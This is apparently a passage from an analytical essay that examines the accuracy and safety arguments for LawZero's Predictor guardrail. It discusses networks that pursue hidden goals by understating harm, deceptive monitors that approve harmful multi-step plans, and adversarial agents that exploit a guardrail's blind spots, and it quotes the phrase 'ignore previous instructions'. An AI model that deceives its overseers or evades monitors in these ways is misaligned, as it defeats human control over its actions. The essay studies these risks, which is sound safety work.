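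A verifier can allow for doubts about the world model by using several models at once, as the definition of guaranteed safe AI permits. Suppose the posterior gives 95% to the theory that the blood stock tends to rise and 5% to the theory that it is equally likely to rise or fall. The limit on the risk of ever running out is then 0.95/1,024 + 0.05, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the second theory, so a better certificate for the first would hardly help. The overseer still has to do Bayesian inference to find out whether 5% is the right probability for the second theory.

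## Apply the checks to LawZero's 2026 Predictor

LawZero's current plan centres on the *Predictor*, a neural network that would estimate the probability that a statement about the world is true. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published two arguments for it, one that its answers will be accurate and another that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version. Intractability is a much bigger problem for the accuracy argument than for the safety argument, but the safety argument doesn't cover many of the harms that a hospital would want an overseer to prevent.

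### How the system reaches a verdict

Before training, a program marks measurements, program outputs and proved theorems in the data as facts. It records everything else as a *communication act*, meaning that somebody said something at a certain time and place. If someone claims in an email that a second copy of the allergy records exists, the program records as fact only that they wrote this. The claim becomes a *latent* statement, whose truth the data don't reveal, and the Predictor has to give it a probability that helps to explain the email. The aim is to train the network to explain what people say instead of learning to imitate them.

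The training target is the posterior given this dataset. The theories are causal models written as programs of any length, with a prior that favours short ones. As usual, the authors assume realizability.

The network can answer a question directly, or it can get help from the *Explainer*, a second trained model that suggests latent statements relevant to the question. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is and how likely the answer would be if it were true or false. With one latent statement z, the probability of y given x is

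$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z) + P(\lnot z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, \lnot z).$$

In the hospital folder example, after one quiet week, if z is "this is the only copy", the two terms are 0.05 × 0.60 and 0.95 × 0.003, and the risk of deletion comes to 3.3%. If z is "a billing program reads this folder", they are 0.15 × 0.02 and 0.85 × 0.035, which also gives 3.3%. Any latent statement gives the right risk if the Predictor's other probabilities are right. But with the billing statement, the 3.5% has to include the danger of losing the only copy. A network that leaves out this danger would put zero in place of the 3.5% and report a risk of 0.3%. The Explainer helps most when it suggests a statement that the network would otherwise leave out.

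With many latent statements, the system samples their truth values instead of going through every combination, so improbable dangers rarely appear.

The guardrail estimates the probability of harm twice, once supposing that the system releases its answer (p<sub>1</sub>) and once supposing that it abstains (p<sub>0</sub>). It withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by at least a threshold α:

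$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \;\ge\; \alpha.$$

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability to this and a 30% probability to harm if that answer is released, so the system abstains. If the probability of harm without the answer were 0.1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 6. To supervise another AI system, the guardrail would compare the probability of harm from a proposed action with that from a safe default.

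Each ruling therefore needs at least three posterior probabilities, one for the answer and two for harm. It may need more, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. An election prediction might sway voters, for example, so the system looks for a number that would still be right after its release. Each of these probabilities is an average over theories, given data. Earlier sections showed that approximating such averages with any guaranteed additive error below one half is NP-hard. The guardrail's rule is even more demanding, because a change in log-odds depends on the ratio between two probabilities, which may both be tiny.

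### The accuracy argument assumes convergence

Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. They don't specify one, and a loss with the right minimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. A network of practical size may also be unable to match the posterior exactly, though an enormous table could store every answer (see the section on trained networks).

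The paper fills this gap with Assumption 4.13, which is that some error limit δ<sub>t</sub> and the share of queries with an error above it both shrink to zero as training continues. The main accuracy results depend on this assumption.

One of them, Proposition 4.14, concerns *epistemic caution*, which means not assigning a statement an extreme probability when the posterior doesn't. At a level of 10%, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement less than 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%, or more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. Every such failure is an error of more than five percentage points, so once δ<sub>t</sub> falls below five points, failures occur only on queries that the assumption already makes rare. The proof is correct, but it adds little to the assumption.

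Claim 4.18 uses a safety margin to allow for error in the estimated risk. If the error is at most one percentage point, a guardrail with a 5% threshold can keep the posterior risk below 5% by allowing only actions with an estimated risk below 4%. This reasoning is sound if somebody knows the error.

The assumption doesn't specify how quickly the error shrinks with training, and the authors leave "the quantification of this computational uncertainty" to future work. Developers therefore can't work out whether a Predictor trained for a year has an error of 0.1% or 40%. If the theories include every program, there may be no general way to determine the error, as with approximations to Solomonoff's predictions. Restricting the theories would avoid this problem, but inference would still be NP-hard.

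The assumption also allows large errors on a small share of queries. If a hospital sends 100,000 queries a day and only ten concern dangerous proposals, a Predictor that is badly wrong on 0.01% of queries could be wrong about all ten.

Assumption 4.13 also fixes the distribution of queries while training improves the Predictor. An agent that searches for mistakes, as described earlier, would change its queries whenever the Predictor changed, so the assumption doesn't cover it.

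Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees. They expect the design to give some protection, since the Predictor treats "ignore previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote, not as a command. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" for any imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's weak points. This could help with an agent that LawZero trains itself. But according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the first job planned for the system is to watch other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, whose training LawZero doesn't control.

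### A safety theorem that doesn't need an accurate posterior

The safety argument addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor that pursues a hidden goal by selectively understating harm. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that always abstains. This definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior.

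Training involves chance, from the random starting weights to the order of the data, so the same recipe can produce many different networks. The theorem groups these into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band. Theorem 5.26 is

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C\,R.$$

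Here is an invented example with three bands and C = 100:

| Loss | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training, at most | Share of trained networks in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Medium | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 9% |
| Low | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

R is one in 10 million, so the bound is one in 100,000. The bound holds because the overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average of the third column, weighted by the fourth, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged.

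The weights in the last column don't affect the bound. Even if inference is so hard that 90% of trained networks get stuck in the high-loss band, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is still at most one in 100,000. The posterior has to exist, because the definitions of loss and danger refer to it, but nobody has to compute or approximate it. This is an advantage over the harm bounds from 2024.

The theorem is useful only if C and R are small. Suppose training raised the dangerous share in the low-loss band from one in 10 million to one half. C would then be at least five million. The theorem would still hold, but its bound would be at least 50%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so they argue indirectly that both are small.

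### Are dangerous networks rare to begin with?

The argument for a small R is that serious harm needs many mistakes that fit together. In the paper's example, a guardrail watches a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The paper says that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

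An appendix takes a more careful approach, representing networks with equal total error as points on a sphere. A point's position shows how the error is divided among the queries. Suppose there are a million queries, of which 10,000 matter for H. On average, those 10,000 queries get 1% of the error. If a network is dangerous only when they get at least 2%, then by the appendix's formula the share of dangerous networks is below about 10<sup>−850</sup>.

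But errors on related queries tend to occur together. Suppose the million queries fall into 100 topics, all queries in a topic share the same error, and H depends on one topic. That topic now gets at least 2% of the error in about 16% of networks, and half of those networks err on the side of caution. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so nearly all of the reassurance came from treating the errors as independent. The authors warn that their estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

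A missing mode can produce this kind of error. If a network omits every theory in which slow manipulation harms people, it may approve all 10,000 chatbot messages for that same reason. If few training queries concern slow manipulation, the omission barely changes the average loss, as with the errors on rare tampered logs, so the network stays in the same loss band as harmless networks.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangerous pattern must be rare within its band whatever caused it, including ordinary approximation error. This is plausible for a pattern that has to get past the guardrail at just the right moments, but less so for a blind spot that many networks share. The hardness results suggest that all efficient networks share some blind spots.

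The strength of the guarantee also depends on the rule that the guardrail uses. In the interview, Bengio explained that strength by asking what evil could come from a randomly initialised network, and answered "Not much, right?" That is fair if the network only answers questions, but it may not be if the network guards another AI system. An untrained network might give every statement a probability of about 50%, including harm if the action goes ahead and harm if it doesn't. The log-odds of harm would then be nearly the same in both cases, so the guardrail would allow the action. If the other system is dangerous, nearly every untrained network would count as a dangerous guardrail, and R would be close to one.

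An absolute limit on the probability of harm would fix this, since a 50% risk is far above any sensible threshold. The authors use an absolute limit in the appendix, where they argue that cautious starting weights make dangerous mistakes less likely, but they formally define the guardrail using the change in log-odds. They leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to later work.

### Does training make them more common?

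The argument for a small C is more persuasive. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it releases an answer, which LawZero calls *consequence-invariance*. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to predict the World Cup. The footballer could predict that Brazil will lose and then lose on purpose. A Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past records gets no reward for making its predictions come true in this way. Developers also can't use later outcomes to choose between saved versions of the network.

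Formally, if future coin tosses are relabelled in a way that leaves the prior unchanged, training must treat the original Predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one example, a number takes random steps left or right, and released forecasts can influence the steps. A Predictor that is symmetric under swapping left and right can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would push towards −5. It could still push the number towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. The authors require this symmetry of the training process, not of every partly trained network, and they concede that it is hard to test from the outside.

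This is a good reason to expect less scheming than from a system trained by reinforcement learning. However, training can make dangerous networks more common without rewarding any consequence. As an earlier section noted, networks tend to underrate theories that take a lot of computation to reason with. If it takes a lot of computation to recognise that a plan is harmful, training on a limited budget will favour networks that fail to recognise it. C could then be large even though no network has a goal.

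Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous networks, or checking whether features that the optimizer uses, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling is also difficult, because R refers to networks before training, and untrained networks almost never have a low loss. The chance of getting even 1,000 yes-or-no facts right by guessing is 2<sup>−1000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues point to sampling methods from statistical physics that might reach these narrow loss bands.

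### Harm from honest mistakes

One wrong answer is enough to get the only copy of the allergy records deleted. The argument for a small R covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it doesn't apply here. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by a lack of data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced their paper, also excludes one-off honest mistakes, along with deliberate misuse. The safety argument therefore avoids the problem of intractable inference partly by leaving out much of the harm that bad inference would cause.

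A simpler result in Appendix A does cover honest mistakes. If the Predictor converges to the exact posterior, its behaviour and risk behind the guardrail converge to those of the exact posterior. This result doesn't need C or R, but it does require convergence, which the authors assume, and an exact posterior that is safe behind the same guardrail.

That last condition isn't guaranteed, because small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If the increases add, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The authors say that anyone deploying the guardrail must establish how the increases combine, perhaps by dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases.

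The theorem applies at every step of training but gives little protection against honest mistakes. The fallback covers those mistakes only in the limit of infinite training, so it gives no assurance about the network a hospital would install.

### Can margins make up for an unknown error?

Bengio and colleagues reply to the intractability objection on both safety and accuracy. On safety, they argue that approximation error may call for more caution but doesn't reward the network for steering the world. They add that sustained deception would require many consistent deviations from the posterior, which the training loss penalises. On accuracy, they point out that guarantees in learning theory are normally asymptotic. They add that the Explainer reduces the error at run time, the guardrail can use a margin proportional to the remaining error, and the system can abstain when its uncertainty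 is large.

The safety reply is strong. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps that the guardrail should block, and the guardrail misses each one half the time. If the misses are independent, the whole plan gets through about once in a million attempts. This guardrail approximates the posterior very badly, but it's a useful defence against long plans. A deceptive monitor could approve all 20 steps. Any rival monitor also has limited computing power, so intractability alone is no reason to prefer one that might also be deceptive.

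The accuracy reply is only as good as the estimate of the network's error. Suppose somebody opens the hospital folder in the first week. The posterior of the only-copy theory rises to 45%, and the average risk of deletion rises to 27.7%. A network that has missed this theory divides the probability between the duplicate and billing theories and outputs a risk of 1.3%. A guardrail that blocks at 4% instead of 5%, to allow for an error of one percentage point, still permits the deletion.

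Abstaining under uncertainty may not help here either, because both theories the network has kept put the risk at 2% or less, which leaves its uncertainty low. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a recipe for training a system to estimate its own error, but that the mathematical guarantees don't formally need it. That is true of the safety theorem, but a guardrail's margins do need an error estimate. Developers could train the estimator on small problems and simulated logs, but it might not be accurate on a real hospital's logs. The 2026 paper lists an explicit estimator for the error in the system's remaining risk as future work.

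Margins in percentage points also work badly for this guardrail, for the same reason that additive approximation works badly for rare catastrophes. If releasing an answer raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.1%, the log-odds rise by 2.3, but a Predictor's estimates with an error of at most 0.1 percentage points might show no increase.

A margin based on ratios would be better. If the Predictor's risk estimates are up to 25 times too low in tests with planted theories, a hospital with a 5% limit could block every action with an estimated risk above 0.2%. This would block the deletion in the example, but also many harmless actions. The hospital would still have to assume that the planted theories are at least as hard to find as the real ones. That may be a reasonable assumption for a guardrail on an ordinary agent, but no theorem in the paper supports it.

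### Responses and planned experiments

Critics of the wider plan have mostly raised other objections. Some say that a system that only observes can't learn what causes what. Bengio answers in the interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what any agent did and what followed. If nobody has ever tried cancelling the backup, the posterior should stay split between the possible outcomes. Another objection is that a system predicts less well if it ignores the effects of its own answers. To address this, the 2026 design has the Predictor estimate what would happen if the system released each answer. Wiblin, who conducted the interview in April 2026, also reports doubts about whether the approach would be technically solid in practice and whether it would arrive in time to matter.

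LawZero has not yet published measurements of a working Predictor. In late November 2026, its research page described the general design and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no test of the Predictor. Be Giant reported that month that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The early versions may not meet the theorem's conditions. Bengio expects to start with what the interviewer called a "scrappy" system, to which the mathematics probably doesn't apply. Fine-tuning an existing language model was already the short-term plan in 2025, but he says it would lose the guarantees. The paper specifies that the Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model. He also plans to train small models, with fewer than ten billion weights, from scratch.

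The stated aim of these experiments is to show that the models become more honest and stop deceiving people without losing capability. Good results would support the claim that training doesn't favour schemers. They would be much weaker evidence about the size of the inference error, because an honest network can still miss the only-copy theory. To measure that error, LawZero would also have to run the scaling tests described earlier, on problems with known posteriors.
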